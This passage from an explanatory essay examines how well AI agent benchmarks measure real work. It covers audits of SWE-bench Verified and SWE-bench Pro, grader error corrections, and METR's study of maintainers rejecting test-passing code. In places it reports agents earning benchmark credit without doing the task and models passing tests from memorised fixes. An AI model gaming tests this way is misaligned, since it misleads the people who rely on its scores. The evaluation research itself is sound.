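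Under a general-purpose open-source harness, the best model passed 65 of the 107 tasks, or about 61%. Zhang reports the best result as 61.7%, which would be one more task. The selection makes the benchmark narrower, but without results on the excluded workflows, nobody can tell whether it raises or lowers the score. The agent might do worse on the excluded work, since judging a factory's honesty seems harder than filling in a form. But that work may also include many letters and product descriptions, which language models write well, and few merchants' everyday requests involve 300 emails and 42 conditions.

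### What a self-contained task leaves out

Dana's inbox is realistically messy, but everything the agent needs is in it. The task ends when the agent saves its reply to the supplier as a draft. At a real firm, the supplier might answer that the price has gone up, and Dana would have to start again.

*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that do digital work, names two properties that benchmark tasks tend to lack. Persistence is how long a responsibility lasts. Some work is finished when the agent delivers a result, but other work continues while colleagues review or approve it, or has to be reopened when something changes. Openness is how much the agent must find out for itself because nobody specified the relevant files, people or rules beforehand.

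Invoice clerks deal with unclear requests and with circumstances that change before a task is finished. For example, a manager might ask a clerk to "sort out the Meyer invoice" when there are two Meyers and the colleague who agreed the discount is on holiday. The clerk asks the supplier for a corrected bill, which arrives nine days later with a different mistake, and by then the approval limit has changed. A typical benchmark version would name the right Meyer, provide the discount agreement and ask for one ledger entry. An agent could be excellent at that and still, in the actual job, enter the wrong Meyer's invoice without asking or forget about the corrected bill.

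Benchmark owners have good reasons to make tasks clear and complete. If a request is unclear, a grader may fail an agent for a sensible interpretation that the owner didn't expect. The same problem arises with tasks for training a model. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a paper about an open model for office work, excludes ambiguous instructions from its training tasks as an artificial source of difficulty. It also requires that every file mentioned in the request exists, and that the agent can resolve any conflict between sources from the evidence it can see. It keeps other kinds of difficulty, such as conflicting documents and failed tools. These rules are fair to the agent, but real office requests can be ambiguous, and a clerk sometimes has to recognise that the evidence is not there and ask someone.

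Some newer benchmarks can test whether an agent follows up and adapts, which a single ledger entry can't. *MerchantBench* makes agents run a simulated online shop in which earlier decisions limit later ones and feedback arrives after delays of different lengths. *E-Commerce Bench* simulates 365 days of business, with several shops, negotiations over multiple rounds and changing market conditions. But the negotiators and the market are invented, so a high score is evidence of how well an agent would deal with real suppliers only if the simulated ones behave like them. Checking this requires comparing the simulated negotiations with records of real ones, not just running a longer simulation.

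### Adjusting a score to a different mix of work

When the benchmark contains the right kinds of task but in the wrong proportions, a user can correct the score with simple arithmetic. Suppose 160 of the 200 tasks in the invoice benchmark are simple and 40 are disputed. The agent passes 80% of the simple ones and 30% of the disputed ones, which is 128 plus 12, or the familiar 140 out of 200. But at one office, half the invoices are disputed. To estimate the agent's pass rate there, multiply its pass rate on each type by that type's share of the office's work, and add the results:

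Benchmark: 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%

Office: 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%

The agent is equally good in both calculations, and only the mix of work differs. Changing the mix can also change which agent scores higher. Suppose a second agent passes 75% of the simple invoices and 45% of the disputed ones.

| | Simple invoices | Disputed invoices | Benchmark's mix (80/20) | Office's mix (50/50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
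| First agent | 80% | 30% | 70% | 55% |
| Second agent | 75% | 45% | 69% | 60% |

The first agent scores one point higher on the benchmark, but the second is five points better for the office's work. Alibaba's benchmark may have a similar problem, since Zhang reports that no model led in every category. The model that was best at requests for quotes and market research fell behind on settling claims and checking that listings follow the rules, and a third model was best at publishing products and handling returns.

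The user also has to decide whether to count invoices or time. If a simple invoice takes a clerk 5 minutes and a disputed one takes 20, the disputed half of the office's invoices takes up 80% of the clerk's time. The first agent will get 55% of the invoices right, but its score weighted by time is 40% (0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30%), which is closer to the share of the clerk's work it can do, before subtracting the time spent checking.

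Reweighting assumes that the office's disputes are about as hard as the benchmark's, which may be false if the office's suppliers are unusually stubborn. It also can't supply a pass rate for a type of task that the benchmark leaves out, such as photographed invoices, so someone has to test the agent on those. Giving more weight to a type that the benchmark samples thinly also makes the overall score less precise. The 30% pass rate comes from only 40 disputed invoices and has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the margin on the overall score grows from about 6 points under the benchmark's mix to about 8 under the office's.

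This is more serious for a small benchmark with many categories. If Alibaba's 107 tasks were spread evenly over seven categories, each would have about 15, and a pass rate near 60% would have a margin of error of about 25 points either way. Some of the changes in which model led could then be due to chance. Zhang advises businesses to hand over the workflows where pass rates are high and stop supervising an agent where they know it is dependable. Looking at results by category is sensible, but 15 tasks are too few to justify ending supervision. An agent that passed all 15 could still plausibly fail nearly one in five such tasks.

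### What the owner has to publish

No user can do any of this with a single pass rate. The owner needs to publish results for each type of task, with the number of tasks behind each result, and define the types clearly enough that an office can sort its own work the same way. Without a definition, "disputed" could mean that the supplier has complained, or only that two numbers don't match. Publishing the result for every task is better still, because users can then group the tasks as they like. An owner who keeps the tasks secret can still publish totals by type.

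The owner should also state whose work the tasks were drawn from, what period that work covers, and how it came to be recorded. Without this, an office can't tell whether the benchmark's disputed invoices are much like its own.

Finally, the owner should report how many tasks were excluded at each stage and why. Dropping a broken task needs little discussion, but other exclusions change what the score means. A buyer learns far more from "we removed 1,900 workflows because we could not reproduce or judge them" than from "real-world tasks". The owner could also have two experienced merchants judge an agent's attempts at fifty of the excluded workflows, with one of them playing the supplier where necessary. The merchants would sometimes disagree, but fifty attempts would probably be enough to reveal a large difference between the agent's performance on included and excluded work.

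## Audits of tasks, tests and graders

A benchmark can score agents wrongly even if it contains the right kinds of task. To find these errors, auditors check whether an agent could do each task as stated and whether a pass means that the agent did it.

The owner of the invoice benchmark could start by quickly checking that their own solution passes every task and that an agent that does nothing fails every task. If the solution fails, the task is impossible or its grader is faulty. But a benchmark can pass both checks even if its grader accepts only the owner's version of a correct entry or overlooks a wrong bank account. To find those errors, someone has to read what agents did and judge it without relying on the grader.

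### Ten popular benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues call the two conditions task validity and outcome validity. They built a checklist from them and applied it to ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven failed on task validity and seven on outcome validity. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a blog post about the same work, reports severe problems in eight of the ten.

In τ-bench, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% passed by an agent built on GPT-4o. In WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on websites, one task was to find how long a route would take. The agent answered "45 + 8 minutes" and WebArena marked the answer correct, although the right answer was 63 minutes.

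The "severe problems" ranged from small biases to errors that made a score nearly useless. Zhu and colleagues estimate that WebArena's errors raised scores by at most 5.2 percentage points. In KernelBench, where agents write code for graphics chips, scores were 31 points too high because the tests varied the input numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data. In OSWorld, where agents operate a desktop computer, changes to websites since the benchmark's release broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser, which lowered one agent's score on those 46 tasks by 28 points.

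Zhu and colleagues chose these ten partly for their popularity, so the results don't show how common such problems are elsewhere. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used an AI agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported major problems in 25.7% of all tasks and in 20.6% of those that tested agents or tool use. The auditing agent makes mistakes, so the true share for agent and tool-use tasks could be higher or lower than 20.6%. On Terminal-Bench 2, where agents work in a command line, it found 14 of 21 defects that the maintainers had fixed independently. On a set of biology tasks, only half of its findings closely matched a list of known defects.

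Some benchmarks have since been repaired. Zhu and colleagues used their checklist to remove 33 points of overestimation from CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes WebArena Verified, a successor to WebArena with revised task wording, corrected answers and new graders. OSWorld also has a "Verified" release, though a later audit found errors in it. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, and the accepted repairs became version 2.1.

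### From SWE-bench to SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks from 2023, has a longer history of audits and repairs. Each task comes from an issue, such as a bug report, that the maintainers of one of 12 open-source Python projects had already resolved. They did so with a pull request, a proposed change to the project that contained both the fix and some tests. The agent receives the issue text and the code as it was before the fix, but not the tests. To pass, its change must satisfy the tests that the original fix satisfied and must not break any tests of existing functionality.

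This gives the benchmark realistic tasks with ready-made graders. But the maintainers wrote the tests to check their own fix, so a different fix that also works may fail. In one issue, a user of the scikit-learn library reported that a function ignored a setting called "copy". The tests required the function to show a deprecation warning with specific wording, but the issue didn't ask for a warning, and the maintainers had settled the wording in a discussion the agent couldn't see.

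OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company worked with SWE-bench's creators to remove flawed problems from the benchmark. OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 problems. Three of them separately rated each problem from 0 to 3 on how vague its description was and on how likely its tests were to reject valid solutions. A single rating of 2 or 3 excluded the problem. The developers flagged 38.3% for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and the screening removed 68.3% altogether. OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified from 500 of the remaining problems.

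GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. An easier mix of problems may explain part of the increase. But average scores also rose among problems of the same estimated difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible ones. OpenAI thought the strict screening rule had probably removed some good problems too, and accepted this to gain more confidence in the rest.

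### The audit of February 2026

Developers used SWE-bench Verified widely for the next eighteen months. By early 2026 the best score was 80.9%, only six points higher than six months earlier, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limits of the models or flaws in the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team re-checked whatever they flagged.

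They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests enforced details of the implementation. For example, a solution to a problem in pylint, a program that checks code, could pass only if it contained a function named "get_annotation", a name the description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One pull request for SymPy, a mathematics library, had fixed three issues, but the task described only one. Models often fixed that one correctly and failed the tests for the other two.

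The flaws affect about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. That is a minimum, because OpenAI did not audit the 362 problems that o3 solved consistently. Few of those can have impossible tests, but many could have tests so weak that wrong solutions pass.

If the 82 problems had really been impossible, no model could have scored above 84%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django, the web framework concerned, had introduced this parameter around version 4.1. It had apparently learned this from Django's release notes in its training data.

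OpenAI then looked for contamination more systematically. It gave GPT-5 the description, the fix and the tests for each problem, and had it question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns to find out what they had memorized. Each reproduced the original fix or specific details of the description for some problems. Gemini did so from a problem's identifier alone. A separate check was meant to ensure that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answers.

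The experiment shows that some of the problems were in the models' training data, but not how many points this added to their scores. OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflected meaningful improvement in real software development. The contamination evidence alone can't support that conclusion, but it seems about right for the last few points when the flawed tests are also considered. A sensible solution to the pylint problem will usually fail unless it uses the maintainers' function name, so flawed problems like this one favor agents that remember details of the original solution.

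### SWE-bench Pro and a second retreat

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which belongs to the data company Scale AI. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects in several programming languages. People added explicit requirements to the original issues so that agents would have less to guess. To make contamination less likely, Scale AI took the public tasks from projects with licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Top models scored around 23% at first, compared with more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that SWE-bench Pro's own list of limitations includes tests that can reject valid alternative solutions.

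The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months, and OpenAI audited this benchmark as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (OpenAI, July 2026) explains the method. An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had those 286 reviewed in two ways.

In one review, AI agents investigated each task several times. They could open the project's files and run its tests, which helped them tell whether a competent programmer could clear up a vague instruction by reading the surrounding code. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced engineers formed their own opinion of each task before they saw the automated analysis. They found 249 broken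 tasks, or 34.1%.

The two reviews also differed on what was wrong with the tasks. Their categories overlapped in 74% of the cases that the AI review flagged. The largest gap was over tests that check too little, which engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI review. OpenAI concluded that its AI review was conservative and undercounted tasks with several problems. Neither count covers the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so both may be too low.

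Some defects are hard to dispute. In one task, the instructions asked for a single space but the hidden test expected two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Whether others count as defects depends on how much guessing it is fair to ask of a programmer. The two counts differ by 49 tasks, nearly 7% of the benchmark, which is more than the gap between many competing models' scores.

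OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation less than half a year after making it, this time without naming a replacement. OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it has a stake in how they are judged, but others have reached similar figures. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had two AI models compare the instructions with the tests, and both flagged the tests as too strict in 35% of the public tasks. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) applied its own quality screen and kept 461 of the 731 tasks, excluding 37%.

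### The owner's repair

In October 2026 the owner published a repaired version. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report that they repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, leaving 642. These changes affected 66% of the benchmark, but this doesn't mean 66% was broken. In 223 of the repaired tasks, only the grading files changed. For example, some scripts had run a whole project's tests when only a few mattered, which could make the computer run out of memory.

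The most common fault in the instructions was leaving out a requirement that the tests checked. In one task, the agent had to list the applications on a Mac. The hidden test expected the name "Sample", but the instructions led agents to report "Sample.app". No agent tried on this version passed. After an engineer added to the instructions that ".app" should be removed, all five systems in the comparison passed.

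In the last round of the repair, AI auditors flagged 200 tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours, or about two hours per task, deciding whether the flags were right. They rejected the flags on 45 tasks. When an engineer changed an instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a solution from the new text. The change went into the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests. A pass is good evidence that the task is possible, but weaker evidence that the tests accept every correct solution, because the second engineer tried only one.

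The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, solved 99.4% of the repaired tasks, and the weakest of the eleven systems tested solved 87.2%. Newer models account for some of the rise from 80.3%, but the repairs clearly contributed too. Of the 27 tasks with repaired instructions, 18 were unsolved by any system tried on the old version, and 15 are now solved by all the leading systems.

Owners who can't pay for 404 hours of engineering can use AI auditors to decide where to look. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 50 complex bioinformatics tasks for less than $15. Such auditors miss defects and raise false alarms, so owners still need people to check what the auditors flag and a sample of what they don't.

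### Errors in grading computer-use agents

Graders other than software tests also reject good work. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures. In these benchmarks, agents browse websites or operate office and desktop software. Two AI models reviewed every attempt, including the screenshots, and disagreed about the verdict or the type of failure in 74. Two groups of people then reviewed all 74, along with 30 on which the models had agreed.

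The final labels show that 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong. In 10.7% of all failures, the agent had done the task but the grader rejected it, and in 4.7% the task was broken. Another 3.3% remained unclear. In one WebArena task, the grader failed an agent that had correctly listed five book recommendations. One OSWorld task required the agent to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

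The rates differed between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Failures examined | False fails | Broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |

These rates are rough because most of the benchmarks supplied about 23 attempts each, but the pattern makes sense. WorkArena's graders check particular records and fields in a business program, where correct results vary little. AssistantBench uses the live web, where search engines stop working and sites require visitors to prove they are human.

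The 10.7% is a share of the failures, so it would be a mistake to add 15 points to these agents' scores. If the same rate applied to the 60 failures on the invoice benchmark, about 6 of them would be false, and the pass rate would rise from 70% to about 73%. That correction accounts only for false failures, because Dong and colleagues did not look at any attempts that had passed. Agents can also earn credit without doing the task. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in 67.0% of recorded attempts on one of the 15 benchmarks they audited in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*

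### Correcting a score for grader error

An owner who has measured both kinds of error can correct the pass rate. Let t be the share of tasks that the agent really did properly. Some of the good work passes, and so does some of the bad:

observed pass rate = t × (share of good work accepted) + (1 − t) × (share of bad work accepted)

Suppose that the invoice grader accepts 95% of good entries and 20% of bad ones. With an observed rate of 70%:

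0.70 = 0.95t + 0.20(1 − t)

0.50 = 0.75t

t ≈ 0.67

So the agent did about 133 of the 200 tasks correctly. The grader passed about 127 of those and about 13 of the 67 it did wrong, for a total of 140 passes. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

To find the two shares, accountants have to re-mark a sample that includes both passes and failures, so audits of failures alone, like the one by Dong and colleagues, can't supply them. The owner also needs to know the shares precisely, because t is 71% if the grader accepts 10% of bad entries and 62% if it accepts 30%. With only a dozen or so bad entries in the re-marked sample, the owner could not tell these cases apart.

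The owner should remove impossible tasks before using the formula, since no agent can do them properly. The shares may also differ between agents, so old shares give only a rough estimate.

For SWE-bench Verified, nobody seems to know well what share of correct solutions the tests reject or what share of the solutions they accept are wrong. Aggarwal and Hu loosened the tests that their AI judges had flagged as too strict and re-graded solutions from the 30 best entries on the leaderboard, which would raise an entry's score by up to 12 percentage points. They call this gain an upper bound because the looser tests also accept some wrong solutions. They also cite SWE-ABS, a project that added stricter tests and found that these rejected about 20% of the solutions the original tests had accepted. The true score behind a reported 80% could therefore be as low as 64% if every solution the stricter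 tests reject is wrong, or as high as 92% if every extra solution the looser tests accept is correct.

### Why false fails matter most near the top

When an agent does little work properly, false passes are the greater danger. If it did only 10% of the invoices properly, the grader in the example would still report 27.5%, and about two thirds of the passes would be false. As agents improve, there is less bad work to accept by mistake and more good work to reject. The same grader, with the same two shares, then gives these results:

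| Tasks done properly | Observed pass rate | Share of recorded failures that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 70% | 11% |
| 90% | 87.5% | 36% |
| 95% | 91.3% | 54% |
| 99% | 94.3% | 86% |

A perfect agent would score 95%. For agents that score close to this, most recorded failures are grading errors, so they show little about what agents still can't do.

On SWE-bench Verified, Aggarwal and Hu's AI judges flagged the tests as too strict in 23% of all 500 tasks, but in 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 entries solved. Those entries solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. This doesn't prove that the failed solutions were right, since flagged tasks might also be harder. But of the solutions that had failed only the tests of the fix, 61% passed after the tests were loosened. For comparison, Aggarwal and Hu forced an AI model to loosen tests that neither judge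 had flagged, and 29% then passed. So easier tests alone explain some of the 61%, but probably not most of it.

Running the benchmark again doesn't remove these errors. A test that requires one particular error message will always reject a good solution that uses a different one. The errors also affect some agents more than others, because some happen to guess the message or remember it from training. If every solution that passed the looser tests counted, 28 of the top 30 entries would change rank, some by as many as ten places. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) calls for every leaderboard to come with an audit trail, including a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. That second score would be most useful for entries near the top.

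### Clean graders and useful work

If an audit finds nothing wrong, the benchmark's owner can say that the tasks are possible and the recorded passes are real. This supports the scoring step of the validity argument, but not the step from performance on the test to performance on the job.

Cleaning a benchmark can make it less representative. Developers estimated that about 22% of the original SWE-bench problems would take an experienced engineer more than an hour, compared with only 45 of the 500 problems (9%) in SWE-bench Verified, even though OpenAI kept as many of the longest problems as it could. Long problems were presumably harder to describe completely and to test fairly. The repairs to SWE-bench Pro added exact values, names and wording to the instructions so that agents wouldn't have to guess what the tests required. This makes the grading fairer, but it removes some of the ambiguity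 of real requests.

A benchmark can also pass an audit and still be contaminated. Dan and colleagues stopped agents from looking up solutions during the test, but they point out that the public fixes are older than the models, which may have memorised them in training. A score of 99.4% on correctly graded tasks could therefore include some remembered answers.

Even a fair test of a new problem checks only what the code does when it runs. It doesn't check whether the code is readable or fits the rest of the project, so maintainers might still refuse to merge code that passes.

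## Maintainers' review of code that passed its tests

A maintainer who merges a change has to keep working with it, as does everyone who later builds on that code. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, an experiment on how often maintainers would refuse code that passes the tests in SWE-bench Verified. A PR is a pull request, and "main" is the official version of a project's code.

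The experiment tests criterion validity by comparing the benchmark's results with the judgments of the maintainers, who decide what goes into the software.

### How METR ran the experiment

METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email. Two work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one on pytest (a testing tool). Their three projects supply 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, and the models' pass rates on those 95 were close to their pass rates on the whole benchmark.

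The AI-written changes came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers reviewed 296 of these changes, of which 265 had passed the automated tests. The other 31 had apparently failed them and served as a separate check. In the main results, METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests.

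The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, where they normally work, in private copies of the projects as they stood when each issue was open. METR did not tell them who had written each change. They either accepted it or requested revisions and gave the main reason. METR asked them to ignore missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any.

METR also mixed in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had originally merged. The maintainers accepted only 32 of them (68%). On average, they rated the human fixes about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so they didn't think the rejected ones were bad. Maintainers can disagree about the last details of a fix, and METR treated the 68% as a measure of that disagreement.

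### What the maintainers decided

The share of issues on which maintainers accepted the change averaged 34.9 percentage points below the automated score across the five models. After METR adjusted for the human baseline, the gap was 24.2 points.

These two gaps imply that, on average, the models passed the tests on about 57.6% of issues and maintainers accepted their changes on about 22.7%, adjusted to 33.4%. Maintainers therefore sent back about six in ten of the changes that had passed, or about four in ten after the adjustment. METR summarizes this as "roughly half", while LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, gives a range of half to two thirds, depending on the model. Someone who concludes from a score of 60% that the agent can resolve 60% of a project's issues is expecting far too much of its first attempts.

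METR also tried counting a change as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The adjusted scores were again about half the automated ones, so the result doesn't depend on maintainers being strict about final details.

Maintainers gave three main reasons for sending changes back: the change didn't fix the issue or contained bugs, it broke other code, or it worked but was badly written. Tests are meant to catch the first two problems, so changes with those problems should not have passed, but the tests don't check for the third. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more changes that passed without properly fixing the issue. They accepted Claude Opus 4's changes only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of Opus 4's failures were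 only in code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a person needs for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was about 50 minutes when success was scored by the tests and about 8 minutes when it was judged by the maintainers. Both figures are rough, because most SWE-bench Verified tasks are of similar length.

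There is weaker evidence that acceptance also rises more slowly than test scores. Their yearly rates of increase differed by 9.6 points, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a difference. Some difference would arise even if maintainers always accepted the same 58% of passing changes, because ten more points on the tests would then add only about six points of acceptance.

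The three projects disagree about the trend but not about the gap:

| Project | Maintainers | Adjusted gap (points) | How much faster test scores rose (points per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 2 | 18.3 | −12.1 |
| Sphinx | 1 | 23.3 | 21.4 |
| pytest | 1 | 43.1 | 23.7 |

In scikit-learn, maintainers' acceptance rose faster than the test scores. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest code, so the large gap there may reflect either the project's standards or that reviewer's strictness.

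### Testing the adjustment

METR's adjustment is a division:

adjusted acceptance = share of issues with an accepted AI change ÷ share of human changes accepted

If maintainers accept a model's changes on 34% of issues, the adjusted figure is 34% ÷ 68% = 50%. To see why this could be right, suppose an agent produces mergeable changes for 50 of 100 issues. If reviewers wrongly reject 32% of mergeable changes, they will accept 34 of the 50, and dividing 34 by 0.68 gives 50.

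That reasoning assumes that reviewers never accept bad work. If they do, some of the accepted changes shouldn't count, and dividing by 0.68 inflates them along with the good ones. The grader formula used for invoices can show how much this matters. For every 100 issues, METR's maintainers received about 57.6 passing changes and accepted about 22.7. With g for the number of changes that really were good enough to merge:

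22.7 = 0.68 × g + (share of bad changes accepted) × (57.6 − g)

| Share of bad changes accepted | Good changes per 100 issues | Gap below the test score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33 | 24 |
| 10% | 29 | 28 |
| 20% | 23 | 34 |

If reviewers accept a fifth of the bad changes, the adjustment does not improve the estimate, and the unadjusted gap of about 35 points is nearly right.

Reviewers seem to let flawed work through. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) tracked 6,774 merged pull requests written by agents. The odds that one needed a later fix were 1.62 times those for human changes in the same projects. Many of the agents' changes may have had little scrutiny. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects, although a maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment. METR paid its maintainers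 by the hour to review, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly, so they probably missed fewer flaws than reviewers in these projects.

The adjustment also assumes that reviewers wrongly reject good AI work as often as good human work. If they accepted 50% of good AI changes, the agents would have produced about 45 good changes per 100 issues, and the gap would shrink to 12 points. METR hid who wrote each change to prevent this bias, but AI code often has a recognisable style, and a maintainer might remember a human fix that is already in the project. Recognising authorship could affect a reviewer's decision. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) studied pull requests for files that configure servers and networks. Within the same project, and allowing for the size of the change, pull requests that disclosed an agent's involvement were 10.4 points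 less likely to be merged than human ones. When an agent's involvement was not disclosed, the difference was 4.0 points. Reviewers may distrust work labelled as AI, or people who disclose their agents may submit different work.

The 68% baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 human changes. Its margin of error is about 13 points either way, and METR's published intervals leave out this sampling error. The gap would be about 16 points with a baseline of 55% and about 30 with one of 81%. A substantial gap is therefore likely, but 24.2 points is much too exact an estimate.

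Owners of other benchmarks could copy METR's design. For example, the accountants who re-mark the invoice benchmark could also receive entries made by experienced clerks, without knowing which are which. If they reject 10% of the clerks' entries, a 10% rejection rate for the agent is no sign that it does worse than a clerk. The owner should also include some entries with known errors to measure how much bad work the accountants accept. METR's design did not include this check.

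### One attempt, old issues and older models

The agents had one attempt each. Human developers usually revise a pull request in response to reviewers' comments, and the human changes in METR's baseline were the final versions from that process. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code, and it thinks better prompting would probably fix many of the problems with style and project standards.

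This considerably limits the result as evidence about useful work. Suppose a fix would take a maintainer an hour to write. The maintainer spends ten minutes reviewing an agent's version, asks for a simpler one, and approves it after another ten minutes. The agent has saved 40 minutes, but METR's method would count its change as a failure. METR asked the maintainers how long each review took and how long they would need to write the change themselves, and it suggests a future study of how long agents and people take to reach a finished change. Agents can do some of their own repairs. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, 69.6% of the later fixes to agent-written changes were written by the same agent that wrote the original change.

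The setting was also artificial. Projects normally run automatic checks on every pull request, such as formatting checks, but these don't work on years-old versions of the code. METR told the maintainers that the changes had passed a set of tests and asked them to review without the usual tools. In a real project, an agent could have used those tools to correct some faults before review, so the study may overstate rejections. It may also understate them, because the maintainers excused missing tests, which they might normally insist on.

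Records of real merge decisions would avoid these problems but introduce others. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 8,106 bug-fixing pull requests from five coding agents. Common reasons for not merging them included failing tests and incomplete fixes, but also workflow and timing problems. A good fix can stay unmerged because nobody got around to reviewing it. The maintainers in METR's study had to decide on every change, so their decisions are a cleaner measure of the code.

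The study's most serious limit for a reader in December 2026 is the age of its models. The newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the best systems now write much better code, so it would be wrong to subtract 24 points from a current score. The study still shows that the share of code that passes tests can exceed the share maintainers would merge by that much. A benchmark owner who wants to call passing code "mergeable" therefore needs to measure the gap again for newer models. Maintainers' standards may also change, since they now review far more agent-written code than they did in 2025.

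### Why METR found so few false fails

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, which found many tests that enforce unstated details. But when METR checked 31 failing changes covering 27 issues, it found only one issue (3.7%) where a maintainer would accept a change that had failed the tests.

The two samples were very different. OpenAI examined only problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently, a group in which problems with unfair tests are overrepresented. METR's 31 changes came from a pilot and a later check, and the models included some weaker ones, which often fail because their code is wrong.

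The two organisations also counted different things. OpenAI counted problems whose tests could reject a good solution, while METR counted changes that the tests rejected but a maintainer accepted. METR's count leaves out unfair tests that an agent failed with bad code. It also leaves out some good changes that the tests wrongly failed, because maintainers who send back a third of merged human work will send back some of those too.

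One case in 27 is too few to estimate the rate precisely. Even if METR had chosen the changes at random, the result would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. At that rate, maintainers would have accepted about 8 more changes per 100 issues, and the adjusted gap would fall from 24 points to about 12. METR's correction used the observed rate of 3.7% and barely changed the results.

### Building the maintainer into the grader

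Asking maintainers to review every change by every new model would be slow and expensive. With its FrontierCode benchmark, the company Cognition tries to write down maintainers' standards once so that software can apply them repeatedly. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's work as a reason for building the benchmark.

More than 20 open-source developers wrote the original 150 tasks for projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each. The agent receives a task description about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, along with the project's guidelines on testing and style. It has to infer the rest from the code, as a human contributor would.

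For each task, the maintainer writes a rubric, a weighted list of criteria. Some criteria are blockers, meaning the maintainer would refuse to merge a change that fails them. The others cover qualities like readability, where a fault would not necessarily prevent a merge. Software runs the maintainer's tests and checks that the agent hasn't changed files it had no reason to touch. It also runs the agent's own tests on the original faulty code, where they must fail, because a test that passes there doesn't detect the fault. An AI model grades criteria like style. Another AI tool can adapt the tests to the names the agent chose, so that a good solution doesn't fail for giving a function a different name, as happened in the pylint problem in SWE-bench Verified.

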